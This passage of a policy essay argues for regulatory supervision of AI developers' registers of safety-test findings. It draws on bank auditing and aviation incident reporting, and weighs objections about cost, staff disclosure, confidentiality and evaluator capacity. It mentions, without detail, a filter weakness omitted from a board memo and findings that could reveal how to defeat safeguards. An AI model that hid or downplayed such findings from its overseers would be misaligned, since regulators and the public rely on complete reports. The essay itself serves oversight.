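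An audit of controls checks only whether they serve their intended purpose. Silicon Valley Bank's auditor, KPMG, approved its accounts about two weeks before the bank failed. Accounting rules let the bank report most of its bonds at cost rather than market value, so its accounts could comply even while the bank was in danger. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of its register even if its tests had missed the worst risk.

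Aviation relies more on reports from staff. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The United States then created a confidential reporting system and had the space agency NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. EU law now requires aviation staff to report certain dangerous occurrences within 72 hours and protects them from punishment for honest mistakes.

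Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody can easily separate the effect of reporting from that of better aircraft, training and air traffic control. Reporting duties also depend on staff recognising a danger. Boeing's engineers found in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on many 737 MAX aircraft, and the company judged that this did not affect safety. According to Boeing, its senior leaders learned of the fault only after a MAX crashed in October 2018. A duty to report dangerous findings would not have covered this fault. This is a reason for AI developers to send a regulator the whole register, including findings graded as minor, and let it question the grades.

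### Objections

Critics of supervision fear that it will turn into box-ticking, and Hughes concedes that governments have sometimes reduced bank supervision to checklists. Inspectors can avoid this by tracing a few findings from the test log to the board's papers. In the example, an inspector who traced the weakness in the biological weapons filter would have found it in the safeguards team's log but not in the memo, an omission that no policy document would have revealed.

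The cost to smaller firms is easier to deal with, because a law can exempt them. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposal would apply only to companies that have very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A firm that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would have no duties under the proposal, even if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It would be safer to require every developer of such a model to report severe findings, and to reserve inspectors and audits for the largest companies.

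Fear of disclosure may do more damage, since a register is useless if staff stop writing in it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who believe the dismissed staff will be more careful about what they put in writing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and a law could add the protection that aviation gives to people who report their own mistakes. The law should also punish companies for leaving findings out, never for how many they record, so that recording every finding is their safest choice.

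Developers' concern about confidentiality is fair, because a finding may explain how to defeat a safeguard and evaluators can have security breaches too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models, though it believed the attackers reached no sensitive information. Bank supervision offers a partial answer, because examiners see everything and publish little. If a regulator could read the unredacted reports in the company's offices, the dispute over redactions would concern only what the public learns. However, this secrecy would make it as hard for the public to judge AI supervisors as it is to judge the Basel Committee's grades of unnamed banks.

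Too few people can do this work now. METR is evaluating models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and has two assessments to carry out at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little compared with the budgets of the companies it examines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could charge its members fees and offer salaries closer to what they pay, but it would depend on the firms it was supposed to control. The ECB charges banks for their supervision without giving them a say in it, which seems the better model.

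Finally, a three-year timetable like the one for BCBS 239 would be far too slow. A company that released a major model every 110 days would put out about ten before the deadline. Bank regulators have a similar problem with banks' use of AI. They fear that formal guidance could quickly become outdated and are expected to rely on broad principles for now, according to three sources in The Daily Record (2026). Banks took years to comply with BCBS 239 partly because they had to connect old systems across hundreds of subsidiaries, whereas the developer in the example has 39 findings in four logs. Within a month, it could agree on one severity scale, list everyone who tests its models and merge the logs. A regulator could allow it a year for harder work, such as linking every finding to the stored record of the test run.
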